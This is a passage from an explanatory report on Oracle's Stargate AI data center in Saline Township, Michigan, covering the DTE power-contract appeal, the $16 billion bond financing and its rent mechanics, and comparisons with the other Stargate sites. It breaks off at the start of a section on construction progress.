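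According to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel on MPSC Not Issuing Decision on DTE’s Data Center Application* (2025), DTE repeatedly said that the contracts needed approval by December 5. The commission met that day without deciding, and approved the contracts 13 days later.

The commission relied on a 1997 Court of Appeals decision, which it read as allowing approval without a hearing when a contract causes no immediate increase in what customers pay, even if the utility will probably ask for more money later. The environmental groups argue that the 1997 court deferred to the commission's reading of the law, a practice the Michigan Supreme Court ended in 2008. They also say that an increase was merely possible in the 1997 case but is nearly certain here. DTE's November table weakens the commission's case if the judges look only at whether some customers will pay more. If they weigh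 the added costs against Oracle's payments, the commission has a better case, but it would still have to explain why the supporting analysis was not on the record.

The commission's main safeguard was a condition that Oracle's payments cover the full cost of serving the campus. The commission also told DTE to bear any shortfall. DTE accepted the conditions on January 15, 2026, but three weeks later Nessel asked the commission to reopen the case. She said in the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Motion to Reopen ‘Conditional Approval’ of DTE Data Center* (2026) that the utility had not fully agreed to them. The environmental groups add that the commission never explained how it would enforce the condition on Oracle's payments. The first real test of that condition will probably come when DTE asks to raise rates and the commission has to decide which costs belong to the campus.

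Collateral is another weak point. The contracts rely mainly on Oracle's parent guaranty, with a letter of credit if Oracle's credit rating makes one necessary. The guaranty is worth least when Oracle is in financial trouble, which is also when DTE is most likely to need it. Six weeks earlier, in a case about Consumers Energy, another Michigan utility, the commission had refused to treat parent guaranties as generally acceptable and required cash or an irrevocable letter of credit from a bank.

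On March 27, 2026, the commission unanimously refused to rehear or reopen the case. Nessel appealed on April 17, and the environmental groups and the Great Lakes Renewable Energy Association also appealed. Nessel and the environmental groups filed their main arguments on August 6. Nessel wants the court to void the approval and order a contested case, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval of DTE’s Saline Data Center* (2026). The Court of Appeals does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

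### What a reversal would do to the campus

A victory for Nessel would not automatically cancel the power supply. If the court sent the case back in December 2026 and the commission took the usual ten months, the commission would decide in about October 2027, two months before the earliest date for full load and more than a year before the latest. The delay could fit within the existing schedule if DTE kept building the substation and batteries in the meantime, but DTE might be reluctant to do so without knowing how it would recover its costs.

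The effect on the campus's first power, due in January 2027, is harder to predict. The court could leave the approval in force during a new hearing. DTE also told the commission that Oracle's subsidiary qualified for its standard industrial rate without a special contract. That rate would carry a shorter commitment and lower minimum payments, so voiding the contract could leave other customers less protected until the commission approved better terms. Voiding it also would not supply the missing capacity at peak hours.

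Problems with the storage agreement are the more likely cause of a smaller or later campus. Under the supply contract, if the storage agreement ends, fails to win approval or changes, DTE and Oracle's subsidiary must meet within ten business days. They can agree on a slower power schedule, or on a way for the subsidiary to pay for electricity from other sources. If they don't agree within 30 days of that meeting or extend the talks, DTE alone decides how much power it can provide and when. The subsidiary must then accept the new schedule or leave the contract and pay whatever exit charge applies. DTE has not said how much of the 1,383 megawatts it could supply without the batteries. The consent judgment prohibits on-site gas plants, which other Stargate sites use.

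The commission could instead keep the contracts but tighten their terms, for example by demanding stronger collateral or making Oracle pay for the grid connection. Paying the whole $460 million would raise the campus's cost, as estimated by Epoch AI, by about 1.2 percent. Oracle would probably accept that rather than give up the power supply, and the campus's capacity and opening date would not need to change.

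## December 2025 to April 2026: who paid for the buildings

On December 17, 2025, the day before Michigan's regulators approved the power contracts, the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl Capital would not fund the Saline campus. Blue Owl, an investment firm, had been the main backer of Oracle's largest data centers, including Abilene and the New Mexico site. Walbridge had started construction in November, before Related Digital had its long-term financing in place.

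### Why Blue Owl dropped out

In its earlier deals, Blue Owl set up a company to own the data center, put in some of its own money, borrowed the rest and leased the building to Oracle. According to the Financial Times' *Oracle’s $10bn Michigan data centre in limbo* (2025), lenders wanted stricter lease and debt terms for Michigan because they had become warier of AI spending and of Oracle's debts. Oracle's lease commitments had risen from $100 billion to $248 billion in three months. The stricter terms made the deal less profitable for Blue Owl, which also worried that the site would run late. A source in Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (2025) said a key issue was that Blue Owl considered the leases less favorable than those in its other Oracle deals.

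Oracle said Blue Owl had lost out to another investor. According to Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025), Oracle said that Related Digital had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options" and that the equity talks were on schedule. Related Digital also said it had picked its preferred partner but would not name it. The Financial Times reported that Blackstone had held talks but signed nothing.

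Both accounts could be true. If Blue Owl wanted a better return than the leases offered, Related Digital had a reason to choose an investor that would accept less. Blackstone later invested, which supports Oracle's statement about the equity. But that statement did not cover the debt, which was about six times as large and took another four months to arrange.

Oracle's shares closed 5.4 percent lower that day. The cost of insuring its debt against default rose toward levels last seen in the financial crisis, according to the bond-market site BondbloX. That was a strong reaction to a change of partner on one site. Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) described the financing as largely proceeding as expected. The broader worry, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle spooks the stock market* (2025), was Oracle's dependence on OpenAI.

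### The search for lenders

Bank of America was trying to raise about $14 billion of debt for the project. In late January, Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle’s Michigan Data Center* (2026) reported that other investors had balked at the risks and that Blackstone was considering lending money as well as investing equity. The final announcement mentioned equity from Blackstone but no loan.

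PIMCO had been interested since late 2025, but only in long-term bonds that would last as long as Oracle's lease, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). Bank of America and Related Digital preferred shorter loans, which usually have lower interest rates. With a short loan, the landlord would have had to find a new lender after a few years, and if the market had worsened by then, the existing lenders might not have got their money back on time. Related Digital also wanted the right to repay early so that it could refinance if rates fell. PIMCO agreed on the condition that its returns were protected.

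Months after the first discussions, Bank of America returned to PIMCO and accepted its structure, largely because the alternatives had weakened. Banks had already lent billions of dollars for Oracle-linked data centers, and some were struggling to sell those loans to other investors, which left them less room to make new ones. Bloomberg's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026) reported the talks on April 7. Two days later, GMT8 Press' *Pacific Investment Management Company intends to sell a portion of the assets* (2026) reported that PIMCO was already looking for buyers for part of the debt and that the parties expected to finish on April 17. They set the price a week after that target date.

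### The $16 billion financing

Related Digital and Blackstone announced the deal on April 24, 2026. GMT8 Press described terms totaling $16.3 billion, which the companies rounded to $16 billion. About $14 billion, or 86 percent, was debt. The remaining $2.3 billion or so was equity. Blackstone contributed about $2 billion of that, so Related Digital's cash contribution was probably small.

The debt consists of bonds that pay a fixed 7.5 percent interest and are due in 2045. *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line* (Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong, 2026) reported that PIMCO bought about $10 billion of them and that the official price was 98.75 cents on the dollar. At that price the bonds yield about 7.65 percent, assuming the repayment schedule described below. According to 杨's *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收*, a Chinese summary of later Bloomberg reporting, PIMCO paid well below the official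 price, so it may have earned a higher yield.

The banks' main job was to arrange and sell the debt. Bank of America structured it, and Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo advised Related Digital. Paul Hastings (2026), the banks' law firm, lists those three and Crédit Agricole as initial purchasers, meaning they bought bonds from the landlord to resell them. Only large institutional investors could buy.

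KBRA (2026), a credit rating agency, gave the bonds a preliminary rating of BBB, the second-lowest investment-grade rating. The Next Web's *Oracle needed the world's biggest bond fund* reported that the financing had closed that week, but Related Digital said in its announcement that closing still depended on customary conditions. Later evidence indicates that the financing did close. KBRA issued its final rating on May 1, and on May 5 PIMCO's law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2026), said it had represented PIMCO's funds in acquiring a large part of the debt. Investors were trading the bonds by July. None of these sources gives the closing date.

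The investors went ahead while the power contracts were still under appeal, as Michigan Public noted the next day. They were also paying for less than half of the working data center. In July, *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (Meerschaert, 2026) reported its estimated value as $43 billion.

### How Oracle's rent repays the bonds

The borrower is RD Michigan Property Owner I LLC, a company that Related Digital and Blackstone created to own the campus. It uses the investors' money to build the shell and leases the campus to Oracle. It uses Oracle's rent to pay interest on the bonds and eventually repay them, and the rest belongs to Related Digital and Blackstone. OpenAI's payments to Oracle are meant to cover the rent, the electricity, the chips and a profit.

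KBRA has published the fullest description of the leases. There are four, one for each of the three computer buildings and one for a building called the Core. The tenant is Oracle America Cloud Services LLC, not Green Chile Ventures, the subsidiary that the state's notice had named as the future tenant. Oracle Corporation guarantees the leases. They are triple-net, so the tenant pays the property's running costs as well as rent. The landlord doesn't even have to maintain the structure after completion.

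The leases also fix the date on which rent begins. Oracle cannot terminate a lease because of late delivery, and it has few grounds for leaving or paying less. It can sublet to an outside company but needs the landlord's consent to transfer a lease to one.

KBRA's announcement does not give the rent, starting date or length of the leases. KBRA says repayment of the bonds does not depend on Oracle renewing, and PIMCO insisted on debt that matched the lease, so the first lease term probably lasts until about 2045, when DTE's supply contract also ends. KBRA gives the campus's capacity as 974 megawatts, which probably means IT power, since it is within 2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate.

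The $14 billion in bonds depends on the campus's cash flow, which is Oracle's rent, and the parent company has guaranteed that rent. Oracle did not borrow the money, but The Next Web understated its role by describing the bonds as a loan against the campus's cash flow rather than Oracle's creditworthiness.

### A worked example of the rent

The size of the debt and the interest rate set a floor under the rent. The Next Web described a schedule of six years in which the landlord pays only interest, followed by 13 years in which it also repays the debt. The example below assumes that:

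- the landlord pays once a year, in equal amounts during the last 13 years;
- Oracle's rent is 1.14 times the debt payment every year;
- the landlord has no other costs.

KBRA's figure for the average debt service coverage ratio is 1.14, which means that, on average, $1.14 of cash is available for each dollar of debt payments due.

In the first six years, interest is 7.5 percent of $14 billion, or $1.05 billion a year. After that, the annual payment is:

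payment = debt × rate ÷ (1 − (1 + rate)⁻ⁿ)

Here n is the number of payments. With 13 payments, the result is $1.72 billion a year. Multiplying both amounts by 1.14 gives the rent in the first row of the table. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

| Debt | Interest rate | Annual rent, first six years | Annual rent, next 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 billion | 7.5% | $1.20 billion | $1.96 billion |
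| $14 billion | 6.5% | $1.04 billion | $1.86 billion |
| $14 billion | 8.5% | $1.36 billion | $2.08 billion |
| $10 billion | 7.5% | $0.86 billion | $1.40 billion |

Oracle's actual rent may rise more gradually than assumed here. Under these assumptions, the rent averages about $1.7 billion a year, and total interest comes to $14.7 billion, slightly more than the original debt. The landlord also owes about $88 million of interest each month before Oracle starts paying rent. It presumably set aside part of the $16.3 billion for that interest rather than for construction.

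Oracle's rent is small compared with what OpenAI is supposed to pay it. At the average price in OpenAI's $300 billion contract, this campus would bring Oracle between $13 billion and $18 billion a year, and rent would take 7 to 15 percent of that. Oracle could therefore afford a considerably higher rent if OpenAI paid in full. If OpenAI stopped paying, even a very low rent would not save the project, because Oracle would still have spent far more on chips.

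### If OpenAI pays late or leaves

If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would take the first loss. KBRA lists nothing in the leases that ties the rent to OpenAI's payments, and its rating depends on Oracle's credit rather than OpenAI's. Oracle would also owe DTE the minimum charge of $228 million a year, plus the cost of the batteries minus their market earnings. One month of missed OpenAI payments, $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion, would about equal a full year of the early rent.

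Oracle could use the chips for other customers or sublet the buildings. The bondholders would lose money only if Oracle failed to pay the rent and the landlord could not find another tenant.

OpenAI's departure would become a bigger risk around 2032. Its contract with Oracle is reported to start in 2027 and last about five years, while the landlord does not begin repaying the original $14 billion until about 2032. If the terms for Saline match the overall contract, OpenAI's commitment could end just as the debt payments rise by almost two thirds. Oracle would still owe rent for another 13 years. It would have to persuade OpenAI to renew, find another customer for the site, or use income from the rest of its business to pay for a building it no longer needed.

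### If Oracle's credit weakens

A downgrade of Oracle would lower the market price of the bonds, because Oracle's promise behind them would be less reliable. It would not by itself raise the rent, since the bonds have a fixed rate and the landlord already has the money. KBRA has said it could downgrade the bonds if Oracle's credit worsens. According to The Next Web, S&P and Moody's both rated Oracle at the equivalent of BBB with a negative outlook when the deal was announced.

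Trouble at OpenAI could quickly affect the value of Oracle's debt. On April 28, four days after the Saline announcement, Oracle's bonds fell on a report that OpenAI had missed internal targets for users and sales (Treasury & Risk, 2026), though OpenAI had not missed a payment.

If Oracle stopped paying rent, Related Digital and Blackstone would lose their profit first and then their investment. The spare 14 cents per dollar would cover little of the loss. The bondholders have a claim on the property, but in the first six years they would still be owed the full $14 billion, so a sale would have to bring in about 86 percent of the project's cost to repay them. That could be difficult, because Oracle would probably fail when AI data centers in general were doing badly, and few companies could use a gigawatt in one place.

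### If the buildings are late

KBRA expects Walbridge to finish the buildings in stages between December 2026 and January 2028. The last date is a month after DTE's earliest date for full load, so the campus may not be able to use all of its power in 2027 even if everyone keeps to schedule.

A short delay might not cost Oracle any extra rent, since KBRA reports a substantial gap between the expected completion dates and the timetable in the leases. If the work costs more than planned, the landlord can draw on a contingency equal to 12.4 percent of the project budget. Walbridge has also agreed to a guaranteed maximum price, which normally makes a contractor responsible for overruns unless the owner changes the work. Related Companies, the developer's parent, has guaranteed that construction will be completed, but KBRA calls the guaranty "limited" without stating the limit.

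In a longer delay, the fixed date would shift much of the cost to Oracle. Rent would apparently start even if a building were not ready, and Oracle would earn nothing from OpenAI for that building. It is not public whether Oracle could recover any of its loss from the landlord. KBRA also does not explain what happens if the buildings are ready but DTE cannot supply them with power. That could be one of the limited grounds for reducing the rent, or Oracle could have to pay full rent for a building it could not power.

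These terms protect the bondholders well against an ordinary construction delay, but much less against a default by Oracle, which pays the rent in every case.

### How the terms compare with Abilene

At Abilene, Blue Owl invested about $3 billion of equity and borrowed about $10 billion from JPMorgan, to be repaid through a 15-year lease with Oracle. Debt supplied about 77 percent of the money, compared with 86 percent at Saline. The Saline owners put in less equity for each dollar borrowed, which leaves less to absorb losses before they reach the lenders. In return, the Saline lenders got a long fixed rate and a lease that should outlast their loan. The interest rate on the Abilene loan is not in the press reports, so the costs can't be fully compared.

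Blue Owl may have lost interest partly because the owners' likely returns at Saline were lower than those it sought at Abilene. A person close to the Abilene deal told the Financial Times that Blue Owl was aiming for a return of as much as 25 percent there. In the worked example, the Saline owners receive about $150 million a year after debt payments at first and $240 million later, a return of between 6 and 11 percent a year on their $2.3 billion of equity. They may do better because KBRA's coverage ratio is a cautious estimate and they will own the buildings outright in 2045. They could also sell or refinance before then, although PIMCO's protections make early repayment less attractive.

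In PIMCO's earlier financing of Meta's campus in Louisiana, Meta agreed to compensate investors, in some circumstances, if it left and the data center had lost too much of its value. Published accounts of the Saline deal mention no such promise from Oracle. The Saline bonds rely instead on a lease long enough to repay the whole debt.

### What lenders were willing to do

Banks and investors had already arranged $38 billion of debt for Oracle sites in Texas and Wisconsin and $18 billion for New Mexico. Saline's debt brought the total to $70 billion. The Next Web's figure of $72 billion includes the Saline equity. Lenders were still willing to fund Stargate in April 2026, but Saline depended heavily on PIMCO, which bought about 71 percent of the bonds. For months, Bank of America had been unable to complete the deal without it.

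In early April, Oracle's own bonds due in 2045 yielded 6.98 percent, according to BondbloX, about 0.7 percentage points less than the Saline bonds. Investors wanted modestly more interest for lending to a landlord with a single unfinished property, even though Oracle had guaranteed the rent.

Investors became more cautious afterward. The Saline bonds traded at about 95 cents on the dollar in July and 88 cents in the autumn. In September, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) reported renewed concern about Oracle and data center debt. By then or soon afterward, PIMCO had sold about half of its Saline bonds, and it declined to join the loans for the New Mexico site. These decisions weaken the case that its original purchase showed confidence in the whole program, since it may have bought the bonds simply because it liked the price.

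By November, conditions had eased a little. Investment-grade bonds backed by data centers leased to the largest cloud companies yielded 1.46 percentage points more than the tenants' own bonds, down from nearly 1.8 in late September, according to PIMCO figures in 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026). PIMCO expected the gap to shrink further as construction delays reduced the supply of new bonds, but it still owns a lot of this debt and so has an interest in that forecast. A recovery that depends on companies building less would also not help Stargate much.

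The fall in price suggests what borrowing for a similar campus would cost, though it does not affect the money already raised for Saline. At 88 cents on the dollar, the Saline bonds yield about 9 percent. Borrowing $14 billion at that rate, on the same schedule, would add at most about $240 million to the annual rent, less than 2 percent of what OpenAI would pay for a campus of this size. Oracle could probably afford that, but finding another investor willing to take $10 billion of the debt could be harder.

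## Spring 2026: how the campus compares with the other sites

Epoch AI published *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the program's seven US sites, on April 17, a week before Related Digital and Blackstone announced the Saline financing. The survey found active development at every site but working computers only at Abilene, and projected that the sites would exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029.

The survey makes comparison easier because it gives every site's size as facility power, which the companies do not. Vantage, for example, lists its Shackelford County campus at 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, the same number DTE gives for Saline. Epoch AI estimated that the Texas campus would need about 2 gigawatts in all, given the hot summers and a cooling system that does not evaporate water.

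### How the estimates work

Epoch AI combines satellite images with permits and company statements. Images taken over several months show when a builder clears the land, puts up steel and finishes the roofs. Later images show the outdoor cooling units. Epoch counts the units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that to estimate the IT power, since nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat. Air quality permits also help because they list the backup generators, which are often large enough to run the whole site.

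Six sources put the facility power of each Abilene building between 139 and 190 megawatts. Epoch AI settled on 147, which comes to about 1.2 gigawatts for eight buildings. At Saline, an image from March 12 showed only groundwork for the first building and no equipment to count, so the survey's 1.4 gigawatts appears to be DTE's contracted supply, rounded. The images confirm that construction has started but can't be used to check the capacity.

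Images also don't reliably show whether computers are running. The survey listed four working buildings and 0.6 gigawatts at Abilene. Epoch AI's later page, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, lists only two buildings for April, because Oracle wrote on April 22 that 200 megawatts were operational. The other two had looked complete from above in March, though fewer cars were parked beside them. Images of finished buildings in Michigan will likewise reveal little about the chips inside.

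### The seven sites

The table starts from the April survey and adds the latest estimates from the group's page on each site. Those pages give IT power, so their figures are lower than the survey's even where the plans have not changed. The dates in parentheses, all in 2026, show when each page was last updated.

| Site | Chip owner | Power source | Facility power (April 17) | Completion (April 17) | Later IT power estimate | Later completion estimate |
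|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | On-site gas and grid | 1.2 GW | Third quarter of 2026 | 824 MW (Nov. 1) | Complete by Nov. 1, 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | On-site gas | 2.0 GW | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 1,400 MW (July 8) | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | On-site gas in April, fuel cells since | 2.2 GW | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 1,750 MW (July 31) | End of 2028 |
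| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | On-site, type unknown | 1.2 GW | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 857 MW (July 8) | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle | Grid | 1.3 GW | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 902 MW (May 22) | End of 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle | Grid | 1.4 GW | Fourth quarter of 2028 | 988 MW (May 22) | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Probably grid | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | 214 MW (Aug. 25) | March 2027 |

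The nearly identical completion dates of five sites don't show that the sites are at the same stage. For three of them, the researchers started with a date around the end of 2027 and added a year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* adds the year because delays are more common than early finishes. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* starts from a stormwater permit and adds the year because of how much work remained. For Saline, the extra year is the one that DTE's contract allows.

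The dates for the other sites come from different sources. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* uses state filings that give a construction date for each of the ten buildings, then allows six months to install and test the equipment. The Wisconsin date comes from an environmental analysis, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* adds that two buildings there were about half roofed in late July. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Lordstown* bases its date on OpenAI's statement in September 2025 that the SoftBank sites could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months.

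The table also gives a single date for all three Saline buildings, while Shackelford's open one by one from August 2027. KBRA, the agency that rated the Saline bonds, expected Walbridge to finish the first Saline building in December 2026. If installation takes the same six months, that building could be running by mid-2027, a year and a half before the date in the table.

### Michigan's share

By the April figures, six of the sites total 9.3 gigawatts, and adding Lordstown would bring that to at most 9.6. Saline's 1.4 gigawatts is about 15 percent of either total. Oracle is to own the chips at five sites totaling 8.1 gigawatts, and Saline is about 17 percent of that. The later IT power estimates give nearly the same shares, 14 and 17 percent. These totals exclude the additional sites in Georgia and Ohio that OpenAI announced later in the year.

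The site estimates also suggest that Oracle has arranged more capacity than it owes OpenAI under the 4.5-gigawatt agreement. Excluding Abilene, which the agreement does not cover, Oracle's other four sites total 6.9 gigawatts of facility power, or about 5.0 gigawatts of IT power on the later pages. If the agreement is for facility power, Oracle could lose the whole Saline campus and still have enough. If it is for IT power, the surplus is only about half a gigawatt, or roughly half of Saline's capacity.

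Even that smaller surplus may not exist. The New Mexico estimate of 1.75 gigawatts is the site's planned 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells divided by 1.4, which leaves no spare generators, and a campus with no grid connection normally needs some. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists 2.58 gigawatts of generating capacity for 1.4 gigawatts of IT power at Shackelford, which is also off the grid. The same ratio in New Mexico would support about 1.33 gigawatts of computers and bring the four sites to about 4.6 gigawatts. That total is so close to 4.5 gigawatts that the agreement may well be for IT power, with almost nothing to spare. If so, Oracle would be about a fifth short without Saline.

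### Why Michigan's computing estimate is so high

The April survey gives Abilene about 1.0 million H100-equivalents for 1.2 gigawatts, or 0.8 million per gigawatt. For Saline, it projects 2.9 million for 1.4 gigawatts, or 2.1 million per gigawatt. The two sites use similar shares of their power for cooling and other overheads, so the difference comes from the chips.

Abilene's figure is based on a disclosure by its developer, Crusoe, that each building holds 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which makes 400,000 in eight buildings. Epoch AI's November update gives a total of 1.02 million H100-equivalents, which works out to about two and a half H100s per chip.

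Oracle has not disclosed a chip order for Saline. Epoch AI projected the campus's 2.9 million H100-equivalents from its power and the trend in computing per watt for leading chips, extended to the end of 2028. The later site pages for Saline, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Milam all have the same ratio of about 2.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power. The Saline figure therefore depends on the campus's size and assumed opening date, not on anything specific to Oracle's plans for Michigan.

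A building's opening date makes a large difference to its estimated computing power per gigawatt. Epoch AI assumes Shackelford will use Nvidia's R200 and R300 chips, from the Rubin generation that follows Blackwell. The five buildings due by March 2028 average 2.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power, and those due later average about 3 million. The table applies three such ratios to Saline's 988 megawatts.

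| Chips assumed at Saline | H100-equivalents per gigawatt of IT power | Total for the campus |
|---|---|---|
| Same mix as Abilene | 1.24 million | 1.2 million |
| Same as Shackelford's first five buildings | 2.20 million | 2.2 million |
| Epoch AI's projection for the end of 2028 | 2.91 million | 2.9 million |

If Walbridge finishes the buildings in stages, Oracle will probably fill the first one before the best chips of late 2028 are available. The campus would then have less than 2.9 million H100-equivalents once all three buildings were running, unless Oracle had already replaced the early chips. A year's delay would raise the final total, because Oracle could buy better chips for the same power, but OpenAI would get no computing from the site in the meantime.

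### The campus against the largest sites

The campus would have 2.9 million H100-equivalents of computing power, about a seventh of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. Its share of the world total will be much smaller when it opens, because companies are adding chips elsewhere too. The April estimates for the seven Stargate sites alone total about 18 million.

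SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest AI data center now operating. Epoch AI puts it at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.48 million H100-equivalents. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus 2 second, at 946. Saline's projected 988 megawatts is about four fifths of Colossus 2's current power, but its newer chips would give it nearly twice the computing capacity.

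Saline is unlikely to be the largest site by computing capacity when it is finished. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, another site would pass 2.9 million around the middle of 2027. Two of Oracle's other Stargate campuses are also projected to be larger than Saline, with 5.1 million in New Mexico and 3.6 million in Shackelford.

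The campus is comparable to a large city in its electricity use. Data centers typically draw an average of 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, which at Saline would be between 830 and 1,110 megawatts. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

### Power from the grid

Saline is the largest of the three sites that rely on the grid, slightly ahead of Port Washington and far ahead of Lordstown. DTE is to supply all of Saline's power. As of April, at least three of the other sites planned gas plants, mainly to avoid long waits for a grid connection. Epoch AI expected that choice to save time but raise costs. Abilene uses both gas and the grid. Oracle describes the site's 350-megawatt gas plant as a backup, and most of the site's electricity comes from the Texas grid (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*).

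Spare transmission capacity near the Saline site let Related Digital avoid much of the usual wait for a grid connection. Oracle doesn't have to obtain turbines or an air permit for a main power plant there, but it depends on DTE to finish the substation and increase the power supply on the contract's schedule. The gas sites and the grid sites are mostly due in the same quarter, so the completion dates don't show that either approach is faster.

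The sites differ more clearly in their risk of losing power. An off-grid campus must have enough generators to keep running when some of them fail, which is one reason Shackelford's generating capacity is well above the 2 gigawatts it is likely to need. Saline can draw on power plants across the region, so a breakdown at one plant should not shut it down. A regional shortage could, because DTE must cut the campus's power before other customers'.

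Oracle also has more freedom to change the power supply at an off-grid site. On April 27, ten days after the survey, Oracle (2026) announced that fuel cells would replace the gas turbines and diesel generators planned for New Mexico. Fuel cells make electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning fuel, though the type Oracle chose usually runs on natural gas. Oracle expected the change to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 92 percent and said construction was still on schedule. The site was at an early stage, and Cleanview found no buildings under construction there as of April. The consent judgment rules out a similar change in Michigan.

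### How OpenAI dropped the Abilene expansion

In September 2025, OpenAI included a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene in its plans with Oracle. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported in March that the companies had abandoned it after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. The Information reported on March 9 that OpenAI had turned the expansion down several weeks earlier.

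Oracle called the recent coverage of Abilene "false and incorrect" the same day. It defended its progress on the eight existing buildings and said it had completed leasing for the full 4.5-gigawatt agreement. *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that Oracle did not address the expansion lease. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, had already confirmed the decision, writing that OpenAI had considered expanding the site but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations."

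Press reports gave several reasons besides the financing. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* reported that Oracle had wanted OpenAI to take six more buildings, but that the extra power was at least a year away. OpenAI planned to put Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, in a different data center. Tom's Hardware described a winter storm that disrupted the liquid cooling and shut down several buildings for days. The storm is the least convincing explanation, since OpenAI kept all eight of its buildings on the same campus.

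The wait for newer chips doesn't explain much by itself either. If power was going to arrive after Rubin went on sale, Oracle could presumably have put Rubin chips in the Abilene expansion. Choosing another campus makes more sense if it could power the chips sooner or on better financial terms. The next tenant's project at Abilene came with its own power plant, which also suggests that electricity was a serious constraint there.

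That tenant was Microsoft. Meta had considered the space first, and Nvidia had paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold it and keep out chips made by its competitor AMD, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware. On March 27, Crusoe (2026) announced that it would build a 900-megawatt campus for Microsoft next to OpenAI's, with two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant. It expected to power the first building in mid-2027.

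Much of the apparent 50 percent gap between Microsoft's capacity and the 600 megawatts that OpenAI gave up may come from the choice of measure. Microsoft's two buildings are each to have 336 megawatts of IT power, for a total of 672, and OpenAI's 600 megawatts may also have been IT power. Epoch AI describes OpenAI's original plan as an expansion to 2.1 gigawatts, the same total that Crusoe now gives for the two companies' campuses together.

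### Whether the capacity moved to Michigan

Neither OpenAI nor Oracle has said that Michigan took over the 600 megawatts. *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (Babu and Singh, 2026) cites a source who said that one of the other campuses under construction would provide the capacity, but it does not name the campus. O'Brien reports that Katti mentioned Wisconsin, but only as one of more than half a dozen sites that OpenAI was developing.

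Ed Ludlow, one of the Bloomberg reporters who broke the story, mentioned Saline in a reply to Oracle. According to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026), he wrote that the larger agreement was still going ahead and included "a site near Detroit" among the projects the companies had added. But Saline had been part of the agreement since October, and Ludlow did not say it would replace the Abilene expansion.

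Saline also could not have taken on another 600 megawatts, because the consent judgment forbids expansion and DTE's contract had fixed the power supply months before OpenAI dropped the Abilene plan. At most, OpenAI could have decided to use capacity in Michigan that Oracle was already building for it. Oracle said it had finished leasing for the agreement, which suggests that it did not need to look for a new site.

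### How binding a site plan is

The Abilene expansion was easy to abandon because the companies had never completed the lease, and OpenAI had called it only a "potential" expansion from the start. By the end of April, the Saline campus had signed leases, a power contract and financing in place, so Oracle would owe rent and minimum electricity charges for years even if it no longer wanted the site.

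This also protects DTE's other customers better than an informal plan would. In Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026), Joshua Rhodes, a research scientist at the University of Texas, worried about who would pay for power lines and substations if companies canceled the projects that needed them. He expected only about a fifth of the electricity demand that had been forecast for Texas to appear. That estimate covers many early proposals, so it would be too pessimistic for a campus with financing and signed contracts.

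None of the public contracts for Saline obliges OpenAI to use the campus, and its agreement with Oracle is private. The sites also have little central organization. The Information reported in February that Stargate had no staff. Oracle wanted OpenAI to take more of the Abilene site but could not make it do so. If OpenAI decided against using Saline, Oracle's protection would depend on whether the private agreement commits OpenAI to that site or only to an amount of computing.

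Crusoe announced Microsoft as the replacement tenant for the Abilene expansion three weeks after the news broke, so demand for large sites was strong in the spring of 2026. Microsoft joined early enough for Crusoe to design the buildings and power plant around its needs. Oracle might not find a replacement tenant for Saline as easily, because a new user there would have to accept buildings designed for someone else, and probably Oracle's chips as well.

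## June to September 2026: construction and the rising cost

On June 1, 2026, Sam Altman, Governor Whitmer and the chief executives of Oracle and Related Companies attended a groundbreaking ceremony at the Saline campus. Walbridge had already been building there for about seven months. The Sun Times News (2026) reported that excavators were working behind the speakers.

### How far the buildings had got

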